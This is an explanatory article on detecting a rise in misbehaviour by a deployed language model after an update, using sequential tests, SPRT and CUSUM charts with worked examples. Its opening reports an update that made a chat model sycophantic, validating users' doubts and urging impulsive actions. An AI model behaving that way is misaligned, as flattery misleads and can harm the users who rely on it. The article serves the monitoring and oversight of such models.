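# Detecting a rise in AI misbehavior after a model update

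## What does it mean to detect a rise in misbehavior after a release?

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, even validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before launch had looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and it began rolling the update back on April 28.

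Detecting such a change from the conversations themselves is a problem in sequential statistics, which draws conclusions while data are still coming in. A deployed model produces a series of turns, each one a reply to a user. Grading every turn would usually cost too much, so the company grades a sample. It must first define the unwanted behavior so that it can be counted. A grader (a second model or a fixed rule) then marks each sampled turn 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and most of the grades are zeros. The misbehavior rate is the share of turns that show the behavior. Before the update it is at a baseline rate, p0, and it may rise at the release or on some later day. Someone has to notice the rise from the grades reasonably soon, without raising so many false alarms that colleagues stop reading them.

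### What counts as an update

Misbehavior can most obviously rise after a release of new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but replies can also change while the weights stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that companies make to deployed systems by layer. The model layer includes further training and compression of the weights. The system layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, the routing of requests between servers or models, and how much computation each reply is allowed. The surface layer includes changes such as swapping one model for another mid-session. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance rules mostly address the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

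Two accounts from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how ordinary these other changes are. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 and initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about Anthropic's coding tool to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited reply length. Both accounts concern the quality of answers more than misbehavior, but the statistical problem is the same, and in both cases Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first user reports from normal variation.

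For monitoring purposes, an update is any change to the system that could affect the misbehavior rate, whether or not it has a version number. The company knows the dates of some changes in advance, but it usually learns when a bug was introduced only afterwards.

### Change point, false alarm, delay

The theory for this situation is called quickest change detection, and it grew out of factory quality control. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a decision maker who watches a stream of observations for a change point, the moment when the stream's statistical properties change. Here the change point is the moment when the misbehavior rate rises. A false alarm occurs when the decision maker declares a change that has not happened. The detection delay is the number of graded turns, or the time, between the change point and the alarm.

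For a monitor that runs indefinitely, false alarms can be measured by the average run length, which is the expected number of graded turns before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A company that grades 50,000 turns a day and will accept one false alarm a year needs an average run length of a little over 18 million turns. The probability of a false positive is useful for a test that someone runs once, but not for such a monitor, because chance alone will eventually set off almost any alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that if the change point is an unknown date, with no probabilities attached to the possible dates, the probability of a false alarm before it is not well defined.

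Detecting a change sooner usually means accepting more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a simulated data stream whose mean shifts after 500 observations by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little to see in a plot. They compute a running statistic and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have caught the shift much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

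### Five failures a day, or ten

Suppose an unwanted behavior appears in 10 of every 100,000 turns before an update and 20 of every 100,000 after it. The baseline rate p0 is then 0.0001, and the target rate p1, the raised rate that the monitor is designed to catch, is 0.0002. If the company grades 50,000 turns a day, it finds an average of 5 failures a day before the update and 10 after it.

A doubled failure rate can be hard to detect from a single day's count, because counts of rare, independent events vary around their average. They follow the Poisson distribution, in which a count of k has probability e^(−λ)λ^k/k! when the average is λ. The variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 failures at the old rate of 5 a day and 3.2 at the doubled rate of 10, and the two ranges overlap considerably. A count of 8 occurs on 6.5% of days at the old rate and 11.3% at the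 doubled rate, so it is only weak evidence of a doubling.

The same arithmetic gives the performance of any rule that reads one day's count by itself:

| Alarm if the day's count is at least | Chance on a day at the old rate | Chance on a day at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 54.2% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 30.3% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 20.8% |

An alarm set at 10 failures a day, the average after the doubling, would go off about once a month with nothing wrong and would still miss a real doubling on 46% of days. An alarm set at 12 matches the classic limit from factory control charts, three standard deviations above the average before the doubling. It would give a false alarm about every six months, and on any one day after the doubling it would have about a 70% chance of staying silent. No cutoff in the table gives both few false alarms and few missed days. The rule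 also wastes information because it treats each day separately. Counts of 11, 9 and 9 on three consecutive days are strong evidence of a rise, but none of them would set off an alarm at 12.

Combining several days of data makes a doubled failure rate much easier to detect. Over a week the company grades 350,000 turns and expects 35 failures at the old rate or 70 at the doubled rate, with standard deviations of about 6 and 8. A natural first test is therefore a single comparison of the failure counts from the week before the release and the week after it. The expected difference of 35 failures is about 3.4 times its own standard deviation, which is usually enough to show that the rate rose. With only one day of data on each side, the ratio is 1.3.

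This procedure works well when the company knows the date of the change and can wait for the week to end. But during that week every user gets the worse model, even if the rise is so steep that two days of data would have been enough to detect it. The comparison also covers only the dates someone chose. In Anthropic's routing case, comparing the weeks before and after August 5 would have tested for the effect of misdirecting 0.8% of requests, and would have missed the much larger jump more than three weeks later. A sequential monitor instead evaluates each grade as it arrives, has no fixed end date, and can raise the alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. It also differs from what Xie and colleagues call offline change detection, which examines a finished record to find when the change happened, and so can inform a postmortem but comes too late for a rollback.

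### Testing again every morning

Repeating a significance test as data comes in makes a false alarm more likely. A team that doesn't want to wait a week might run the before-and-after test every morning on all the data so far, and act the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. A result is significant at that level if data so extreme would turn up at most 5% of the time when nothing had changed. That 5% applies to a single test, and each further test adds another chance of getting a significant result by luck.

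Medical statisticians worked out the cost decades ago, because doctors who run clinical trials face the same temptation. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organizers of cancer trials and found that 33 of 40 had analyzed their results while the trial was still running, and that 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. He gave the chance of at least one false positive when investigators test accumulating data repeatedly at the 5% level, for two treatments that are in truth equally good:

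| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

If a team tests daily, the risk of a false alarm passes 25% within three weeks and 50% within three years, even if the model hasn't changed. Pocock calculated these figures for normally distributed data and evenly spaced looks, using a test that counts differences in either direction, and reported broadly similar results for other kinds of data. The growth in risk slows because successive tests share most of their data. The test on day 21 includes the data from the first 20 days, so it seldom gives a different result from the test on day 20. If the team tested each day's grades separately, the tests would be independent and the risk would rise much faster, reaching 64% after 20 tests that each have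 a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Pocock's paper corrects for repeated looks at the data by requiring a stricter significance level at each one. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each look must meet a level of about 1% if there are ten looks, or 0.75% if there are twenty. Pocock applied this to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, which required a level of 1.58% at each. At the last analysis, the difference between the two drug combinations was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter one, and he called it "interesting but inconclusive". The investigators must fix the number of looks in advance to use this correction.

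Technology companies still struggle with this in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a product to random groups of users and normally read the result on a fixed date. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), writing from Meta, report in *Let Them Peek* that experimenters frequently watch the results and stop early, which inflates the false-positive rate. They propose daily looks from day 5 until a set last day, with stopping boundaries adjusted for the repeated looks. On about 2,000 of Meta's online experiments, this cut the average duration from 14 days to 8, with error rates consistent with their targets. The design works well for a product team that must decide by a deadline. A team monitoring a deployed model could likewise plan thirty daily looks after each release, but those looks would not detect a routing bug that appeared on day 31.

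Other methods don't require a planned end date. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary significance results "wholly unreliable" for users who monitor their tests continuously, and construct a replacement that remains valid whenever the user decides to stop. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares the two kinds of test on survey data with no real effect, testing after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th, for a total of 241 looks. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the replacement's rate stayed under 5% throughout. Perini and colleagues object that when a deadline does exist, an open-ended method reserves part of its error allowance for looks that will never take place. This objection is much weaker for a monitor with no planned end.

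### A factory chart for a language model

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, Yao Xie (2026) proposes routinely treating deployed language models this way. Xie, who also co-wrote the 2021 survey of change detection, regards trustworthy deployment as a problem of statistical process control, which factories have used since the 1920s to distinguish a machine that has gone out of adjustment from normal variation in its output. The question for a deployed system shifts, in her words, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

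Her scheme begins with a score for each completed interaction, which could be a measure of calibration, a human correction, or an error rate for some group of users. The 0 or 1 from a grader is the simplest case. The company estimates how the score behaves in a reference period and combines the incoming scores into a detection statistic W. It raises the alarm at the first moment τ when W exceeds a threshold b:

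τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b,

where Z₁, …, Z_t are the scores so far. The choice of b keeps false alarms in check under the reference conditions. After an alarm the company might send cases to human review, fall back on another system or suspend a feature. Xie wants this monitoring alongside evaluation before release, because good results at launch can lapse later as prompts, user populations, retrieved documents or the model itself change.

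The paper is a position piece with no experiments or data from a deployed model, so it supports the choice of framework but doesn't show how well a monitor would perform on real traffic. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, has since applied the argument within a single reply, where the change point is the word at which the model starts to make things up. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), his best detectors reacted within 11 to 13 tokens to the onsets they caught, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the onsets. Such detectors are usually scored on how well they classify tokens on average, which doesn't measure how quickly they react.

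The factory comparison is weakest on independence, as Xie acknowledges. A user's next prompt depends on the last reply, and tools and retrieved documents carry effects from one interaction to the next, so she would model the stream of interactions as a dependent process. Perini and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta, where the same users return on consecutive days. Each extra day therefore adds less information than a day of new users would, and a test that ignores this will produce too many false positives. The Poisson percentages for 5 and 10 failures a day also depend on turns being independent. If a few heavy users or long conversations account for many of the failures, the daily counts will vary more than those percentages suggest, and an alarm at 12 will go off more than twice a year.

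## How does a sequential test check a new release against the old rate?

A company usually knows when it released a new version of its model. If the misbehavior rate changed at the release, every graded turn from the new version comes from after the change, so the company doesn't have to search for the date. It only has to decide whether the new version misbehaves at the baseline rate p0 or at the target rate p1. The standard method for making such a decision while the data are still coming in is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald (1945) presented in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

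The test begins with the first graded turn from the new version. In a staged rollout, where the company releases the update to a growing share of traffic, the test ignores turns from the old version. The value of p0 comes from earlier grades, and the test treats it as exactly known.

### Scoring each turn

After every graded turn, the test compares how probable the grades so far would be at the two rates. If turns are independent, the ratio of these probabilities is a product with one factor per turn. A failure contributes the factor p1/p0 and a clean turn contributes (1−p1)/(1−p0). Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum, the log-likelihood ratio, to which each turn adds a fixed score. With 10 failures per 100,000 turns before the update and 20 after it, the scores are:

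failure: ln(p1/p0) = ln(0.0002/0.0001) = +0.693

clean turn: ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)) = ln(0.9998/0.9999) = −0.000100

One failure therefore cancels about 6,930 clean turns. At the old rate a failure turns up about once in 10,000 turns, which is too seldom to make up for the clean turns in between, so the sum tends to fall. At the doubled rate a failure turns up about once in 5,000 turns, and the sum tends to rise. The average change per turn is:

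at the doubled rate: 0.0002 × 0.693147 − 0.9998 × 0.000100015 = +0.0000386

at the old rate: 0.0001 × 0.693147 − 0.9999 × 0.000100015 = −0.0000307

The first of these figures, the information per turn, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how quickly evidence accumulates that data from one distribution do not come from another. At 50,000 graded turns a day, the sum rises by an average of 1.93 a day if the rate has doubled and falls by an average of 1.53 a day if it hasn't. Wang and Xie (2022) point out in *Sequential change-point detection* that the average score is always negative before a change and positive after it, as long as the two distributions are specified correctly.

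### The two stopping limits

The test stops when the sum reaches one of two limits. At the upper limit it raises the alarm, and at the lower limit it accepts the old rate. Their positions depend on two error probabilities that the company chooses. The first, α, is the chance of an alarm when the rate is still p0. The second, β, is the chance of accepting the old rate when the true rate is p1. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are:

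upper limit: ln((1−β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.01) = ln 90 = 4.50

lower limit: ln(β/(1−α)) = ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29

*Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) gives a short argument for these formulas. Let B be the likelihood ratio at the upper limit. Every sequence of grades that ends the test there is at least B times as probable at the target rate as at the baseline rate. At the target rate, the probabilities of these sequences add up to 1−β, the chance of a correct alarm. At the baseline rate, they add up to the chance of a false alarm, which is therefore at most (1−β)/B. Setting this bound equal to α gives B = (1−β)/α, which is 90 here. Similarly, if A is the likelihood ratio at the lower limit, β is at most A(1−α), and setting the two equal gives A = β/(1−α).

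The argument covers sequences of every length, so the company can check the sum after each turn without increasing the risk of a false alarm. With the daily significance tests in Pocock's table, each extra check raises that risk. The limits are approximate because the sum usually jumps a little past the upper limit instead of landing on it, which puts the false alarm rate slightly below α.

For someone watching a dashboard, the limits are easier to read as failure counts:

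| Turns graded so far | Accept the old rate if failures are at most | Raise the alarm if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 21 |
| 150,000 | 18 | 29 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 36 |

The SPRT catches the three days with 11, 9 and 9 failures that a daily alarm set at 12 would miss. The sum is 2.6 after the first day and 3.9 after the second. It reaches 5.1 after the third, which is high enough to raise the alarm.

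The test can't raise an alarm before the seventh failure, because six failures in a row add only 4.16. It can accept the old rate after about 23,000 turns if all of them are clean, and each failure postpones that by another 6,930 turns. Independence matters because so few failures can set off an alarm. If the company graded every turn of one long conversation in which the model misbehaved seven times in a row, that conversation alone could do it. Grading at most one turn per conversation removes this particular risk.

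### How many turns the test needs

The number of turns before the test stops varies from run to run, but its average follows from a result known as Wald's equation. The average value of the sum when the test stops equals the average score per turn multiplied by the average number of turns. If the rate has doubled, the sum ends near 4.50 with probability 90% and near −2.29 with probability 10%. Dividing the average of these end points by the information per turn gives:

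(0.90 × 4.500 − 0.10 × 2.293) / 0.00003863 = 3.821 / 0.00003863 ≈ 99,000 turns

If the rate has not changed, the end points have probabilities of 1% and 99%:

(0.99 × 2.293 − 0.01 × 4.500) / 0.00003069 = 2.225 / 0.00003069 ≈ 72,000 turns

At 50,000 graded turns a day, the test takes about two days on average to confirm that the misbehavior rate has doubled, and about a day and a half to rule out a doubling when the rate hasn't changed.

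A test with a fixed sample size would need more. It grades n turns, counts the failures once, and raises the alarm if the count is above a cutoff. With the same two error probabilities, the usual normal approximation gives:

n = (2.326 × √(p0(1−p0)) + 1.282 × √(p1(1−p1)))² / (p1−p0)²

= (0.02326 + 0.01812)² / 0.0001² ≈ 171,000 turns

A standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 with probability 1% and 1.282 with probability 10%. The fixed test therefore takes nearly three and a half days, and the SPRT needs about 42% less grading when the rate has doubled.

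Both calculations use approximations that slightly underestimate the number of turns needed. The SPRT calculation ignores the jump past the upper limit, which averages about 0.24 because each failure adds 0.693 at once. Including it raises the SPRT's average to about 105,000 turns and lowers its false-alarm probability to about 0.8%. The fixed-test calculation treats failure counts as normally distributed. With the Poisson distribution, the fixed test needs about 186,000 turns and a cutoff of 30 failures. After both corrections, the SPRT needs about 44% fewer turns on average than the fixed test, so the comparison hardly changes.

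Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how large this saving can be for a continuous random process that approximates the running sum when each observation carries little information. If the two error probabilities are equal, the SPRT reduces the average sample size by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 46% when both probabilities are 10% and 58% when both are 1%. A 70% saving requires error probabilities of about 2 in 10 million.

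The saving is smaller for a company that wants false alarms to be much rarer than missed rises. Doerks and colleagues show that when the two error rates are unequal, the saving can almost disappear under one of the two hypotheses. Their formulas give a saving of 41% for a doubled rate when α is 1% and β is 10%. If the company lowered α to one in a million and kept β at 10%, the saving would fall to about 33%.

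These are averages, and a single run can take much longer. If the rate has doubled, roughly one SPRT run in ten will still be undecided after 171,000 turns. A team with a firm deadline would have to cap the sample size and accept somewhat different error probabilities.

When the SPRT raises an alarm, the failure rate up to that point tends to overstate the rise, because the alarm comes when failures have recently been frequent. Coad notes that even normally unbiased estimates become biased when the data determine when sampling stops. For example, an alarm after 14 failures in 50,000 turns gives an observed rate of 28 per 100,000, but the true rate may well be 20. The company needs to grade more turns to find out how much worse the new version is.

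### Why no other test is faster on average

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Such a test therefore cannot confirm a doubling sooner on average, even if it takes longer to clear an unchanged model.

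Coad also derives a lower bound on the average number of observations that applies to every test of two such hypotheses. For the running example, the bound equals the 99,000 turns calculated above, so no other way of combining the same grades can lower the average while keeping the error rates at 1% and 10%. To finish sooner, the company would have to grade more turns per day, choose an outcome that carries more information per turn, or accept larger error rates.

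Real traffic only partly meets the theorem's conditions. Each hypothesis must fully specify the distribution of the data, which here means exact values for p0 and p1. If p1 is unknown, the company can average the likelihood ratio over several possible values or use the value that fits best, though this makes the test somewhat slower. The observations must also be independent and have the same distribution. The theorem covers the average sample size only at exactly p0 and p1, so it doesn't establish how the test performs at other rates.

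### When the true rate lies in between

An update is unlikely to double a misbehavior rate exactly. It might raise it from 10 failures per 100,000 turns to 12 or 15, or it might triple it. Wald's approximations give the behavior of the same test, with the same two limits, at other true rates:

| True failures per 100,000 turns | Chance of an alarm | Average turns before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 72,000 |
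| 12 | 7% | 108,000 |
| 15 | 43% | 151,000 |
| 20 | 90% | 99,000 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 41,000 |

The test is slowest when the true failure rate is near the middle of the range. At about 14.4 failures per 100,000 turns, the effects of failures and clean turns on the sum cancel out on average, so the sum reaches one of the limits only by chance. A tripled rate usually sets off the alarm within a day, although the test was designed to detect a doubling.

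Anderson (1960), in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, considered it a disadvantage that the SPRT takes longest in the cases where the decision matters least. For normally distributed data, he replaced the two constant limits with straight lines that depend on the number of observations, and ended the test at a maximum sample size. In the two cases he computed, this considerably reduced the average sample size when the true value lay between the two hypotheses. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, such a change can't make the test faster on average when either hypothesis is exactly true.

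Whether the middle range matters depends on the behavior. If the company can tolerate 15 failures per 100,000, a 57% chance of passing such a model is harmless. For a dangerous behavior it might not be, and the company should then set p1 at 15. Confirming a rise of that size would take about 353,000 turns on average, or seven days of grading instead of two. In either case, when the test accepts the old rate, the company has good evidence against a doubling and much weaker evidence against a smaller rise.

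### Bristol and Shipman

Medical statisticians have applied the SPRT to rare and serious harm in hospital and general practice records. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied the test to three sets of past records to see when it would have raised an alarm. The first covered children under one year old who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The second covered patients aged 65 and over treated between 1979 and 1997 by Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. The third covered adults operated on by a team of heart surgeons in London.

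With limits the researchers considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register. It could have raised one about Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison death rate. The London surgeons' results did not differ significantly from those expected.

The tests were risk-adjusted, meaning that the expected chance of death varied by patient. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the scores for a test that looks for a doubling in the odds of death. If a patient had a 1% risk of dying, a death adds 0.68 to the sum and a survival subtracts 0.01. If the risk was 30%, a death adds only 0.43 and a survival subtracts 0.26. A surgeon who takes on difficult cases therefore doesn't build up a high sum just because more patients die. A company could similarly give medical questions and requests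 for code different baseline rates. It would still need a holdback group, a random share of traffic kept on the old version, to rule out unexpected changes in its users as the cause of a rise.

Detecting Shipman at the earlier of the two dates could have prevented most of his killings. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe him as "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. The woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th victim, and the public inquiry attributed 215 confirmed and 45 probable killings to him in total. But they stress that detection was only theoretical, because no one had data on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients at the time.

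The two possible detection dates are 12 years apart because the analyses used different records and standards of comparison, although the doctor and the number of victims were the same. The later date was about a year before his arrest. A company whose estimate of p0 is too high would also detect a problem late, because its test would treat some of the extra failures as normal.

Spiegelhalter and Best also consider the effect of monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. A test's error probabilities apply to each doctor separately, so a false-alarm probability of 1% would have put about 270 innocent doctors under suspicion by chance. A feasibility study for the inquiry used a related chart on 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999, and 12 crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had a substantial proportion of their patients' deaths in care homes, which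 probably explained their high rates. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such methods for screening, followed by a cautious investigation.

A company that tests each release for 100 behaviors, with α at 1% for each test, should expect an average of one false alarm per release even if the model hasn't become worse. It can lower α, which increases the number of turns each test needs, or plan for someone to investigate each alarm.

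The Bristol and Shipman results are evidence that the test can detect harm in real records. They are weaker evidence of how well it would detect harm that nobody yet knew about, because the analysts already knew which doctor was a murderer and which hospital had come under scrutiny. Only the London surgeons' results, which raised no alarm, give some idea of what the test does when nothing is wrong.

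### What happens after the test accepts

The SPRT checks a release once and then stops. If the new version runs at the old rate, the test accepts it after about a day and a half on average, and cannot detect a rise that comes later. In Anthropic's routing case, a test begun on August 5 would, at this pace, almost certainly have ended long before the jump at the end of the month.

The company could remove the lower limit and keep adding to the sum. The chance of ever raising a false alarm would still be at most 1 in 90, since the argument for the upper limit doesn't depend on the lower one. But the sum keeps falling while the model behaves normally, so a later rise in misbehavior would take longer to detect. Steiner and Woodall describe the same problem in a chart that surgeons use, where a long run of good results builds up "credit" that hides a later deterioration. In the running example,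 the sum would fall by about 1.53 a day and be near −46 after 30 days. If the rate then doubled, the sum would rise by about 1.93 a day and take about 26 days to reach the upper limit, compared with a little over two days if it started from zero.

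## How does a CUSUM chart catch a change whose date is unknown?

The running sum in Wald's test can fall without limit while a model behaves normally, so a test that has already run for 30 days would need another 26 to detect a doubling. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a chart that prevents this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would drop below zero. With this cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a company can watch a model for months and still detect a doubling within about three days of its start.

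### Why the release log may not give the date

Companies log their releases, but the misbehavior rate may not change on a release date, for example when a company rolls out an update in stages. Suppose an update doubles the rate from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 turns. When the update serves a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is only 11 per 100,000, and when it serves half, the rate is 15. A CUSUM over all traffic starts to climb, on average, only after the rate passes the break-even point of about 14.4 per 100,000, when the update serves about 44% of turns. A company whose logs show which version wrote each turn can avoid this delay by monitoring the new version separately.

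Behavior can also change between releases. The three faults behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did not change the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the lower reasoning setting to March 4 and the caching bug to March 26. A line was added to the system prompt on April 16. Anthropic made corrections on April 7 and April 10 and had reversed or fixed all three faults by April 20. The tool's behavior therefore changed on six dates in less than seven weeks. Each change affected a different share of traffic, and Anthropic reports that neither its own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

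A fault can also start small and grow, as the routing error that began on August 5, 2025 did after August 29. Anthropic had introduced two more bugs with deployments on August 25 and 26, so quality could have dropped on at least four dates that month.

### The reset at zero

The chart uses the same scores as Wald's test: +0.693 for a failure and −0.000100 for a clean turn. It starts at S₀ = 0, and after each graded turn its value is:

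S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + score of turn t)

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches the threshold b.

The reset has an exact meaning in terms of likelihood. If the rate doubled at turn k, the log-likelihood ratio at turn t is the sum of the scores from turn k to turn t. Nobody knows k, so the natural statistic is the largest of these sums:

S_t = the maximum, over k from 1 to t+1, of (score of turn k + … + score of turn t)

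The case k = t+1 means that no change has happened yet, and its sum is zero. Each new turn adds its score to all of the existing sums, so the largest one stays the largest. The only new candidate is again "no change yet", with a sum of zero. The new maximum is therefore the larger of zero and the old maximum plus the new score, which is Page's rule. As Wang and Xie point out, the company doesn't need to store past data for this. It keeps one number, although the chart in effect compares every possible change date after every turn.

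A CUSUM chart can use scores other than log-likelihood ratios, provided that the average score is negative before the change and positive after it. For example, a company could chart a grader's confidence instead of its 0 or 1. In *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, one score averaged zero before the change, which would have let the chart drift upward by chance. The study therefore subtracted a constant halfway between the score's averages before and after the change.

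### A short run by hand

In this example the threshold is 6.1, which gives about one false alarm a year at 50,000 graded turns a day. The table shows the chart during two small rises and then a real doubling. It assumes the failures after the doubling are spread evenly enough to keep the chart above zero.

| What the grader finds | Value of the chart afterwards |
|---|---|
| A failure, with the chart at zero | 0.693 |
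| 3,000 clean turns | 0.393 |
| A failure | 1.086 |
| 12,000 clean turns | 0 |
| A failure, the first since the rate doubled | 0.693 |
| 11 failures in the next 50,000 turns | 3.318 |
| 9 failures in the next 50,000 turns | 4.557 |
| 9 failures in the next 50,000 turns | 5.795 |
| 2,000 clean turns | 5.595 |
| A failure | 6.288 (alarm) |

The chart reaches zero after about 10,860 of the 12,000 clean turns and stays there, so the remaining clean turns don't count against a later rise. After the doubling, the counts of 11, 9 and 9 would have been enough for the SPRT, whose upper limit was 4.50. The CUSUM needs one more failure, which comes about an hour into the fourth day.

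The CUSUM needs a higher threshold than the SPRT because it never stops testing. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, recalls Page's observation that the chart is equivalent to a series of SPRTs with limits at zero and b, in which a new test begins whenever the last one ends at zero. The average run length is then the average length of one test divided by its chance of ending in an alarm. If failures arrive independently at the old rate, a failure that lifts the chart off zero has about 1 chance in 560 of leading to an alarm before the chart returns to zero. Each cycle, including the wait at zero, takes about 32,000 turns, so the average time between false alarms is about 18 million turns, or a year. With the SPRT's limit of 4.50, it would be about 70 days.

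*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that hospitals using these charts set the threshold. They can fix the average time to a false alarm at, say, five years, or they can limit the share of normally performing hospitals that set off an alarm within five years. The threshold of 6.1 follows the first approach.

### Counting failures or measuring gaps

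For grades of 0 and 1, Page's chart is known as the Bernoulli CUSUM, after the name for a variable with two possible values. Reynolds and Stoumbos published a version of it in 1999. Its first major field application was in surgery, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), where it tracked whether a surgeon's death rate had moved from an acceptable level. Gomon and colleagues write the score of a case as:

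X × ln(p1(1−p0) / (p0(1−p1))) + ln((1−p1)/(1−p0))

Here X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With the running example's rates, this gives +0.693 and −0.000100, as before.

Dividing everything by the first logarithm makes the chart easier to read. Each turn then subtracts 1/6,931, each failure adds 1, and the alarm goes off at 8.8. The chart's value is the number of failures since it was last at zero, minus an allowance of one per 6,931 turns, which is the break-even rate of 14.4 failures per 100,000. Nine failures in quick succession are enough to set off the alarm.

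The company can run the same chart on the gaps between failures. If the chart stood at V after the last failure and g clean turns have followed, its value after the next failure is:

max(0, V − 0.000100 × g) + 0.693

Since the chart rises only at a failure, the alarm comes at the same turn as before. At the old failure rate, the chart needs about five updates a day instead of 50,000. This version is convenient when the log stores only the failures and a running count of graded turns. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes an older approach that transforms the gaps between failures to look roughly normal so that standard charts apply, a step the CUSUM doesn't need.

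Many existing charts for several kinds of event update only after every kind has occurred again, as Parakulum and Li (2025) observe in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*. If a company used such a chart to track one behavior that appeared five times a day and another that appeared once a week, the chart could fail to show a surge in the common one for days. Parakulum and Li propose a CUSUM for two kinds of event that updates at every event.

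### A head start after a release

A change is more likely just after a release than on an ordinary day. Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 that the chart should start above zero in such cases, which is called a head start. Polunchenko's formula for the chart is the same as Page's, except that the starting value S₀ can be anything from zero up to the threshold. A common choice is half the threshold, which is 3.05 here.

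If the release really has doubled the misbehavior rate, the head start saves about a day. Treating failures as a Poisson process gives these averages for a threshold of 6.1:

| | Chart starts at zero | Chart starts at 3.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to the alarm if the rate doubled at the start | 138,000 (2.8 days) | 84,000 (1.7 days) |
| Turns to a false alarm if the rate never changes | 18.0 million (361 days) | 17.5 million (350 days) |
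| Chance of a false alarm before the chart first returns to zero | not applicable | 3.6% |

If the release hasn't changed anything, the chart falls back to zero in about two days on average and then continues as an ordinary CUSUM. The average time to a false alarm therefore hardly changes. But the extra false alarms all come in the first days after a release, when engineers already expect trouble and may roll back a good update.

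False alarms also increase with the number of releases, because each release restarts the chart at 3.05. With twelve releases a year, the company should expect roughly 0.4 false alarms on top of the usual one. Raising the threshold from 6.1 to about 6.4 would bring the total back to about one a year and delay a true alarm by around four hours. This trade-off is worthwhile for most companies, but less so for a team that changes a prompt or a setting every day, because its chart would almost never start from zero.

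### Other charts for the same grades

A Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, tests each day's count by itself. Parakulum and Li call this type of chart ineffective at detecting small to moderate changes, and the running example supports this. An alarm set at 13 failures a day goes off falsely about every 495 days and takes 4.8 days on average to catch a doubling. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate takes about 2.9 days.

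The Shewhart chart works best for large jumps. Polunchenko lists an optimality result for it that concerns the chance of catching a change immediately, rather than the average delay. If failures rose from 5 to 25 a day, the daily count would almost certainly exceed 13 on the first day. The CUSUM would also catch such a jump within a day, so the main reason to keep a Shewhart chart as well is that anyone can read one.

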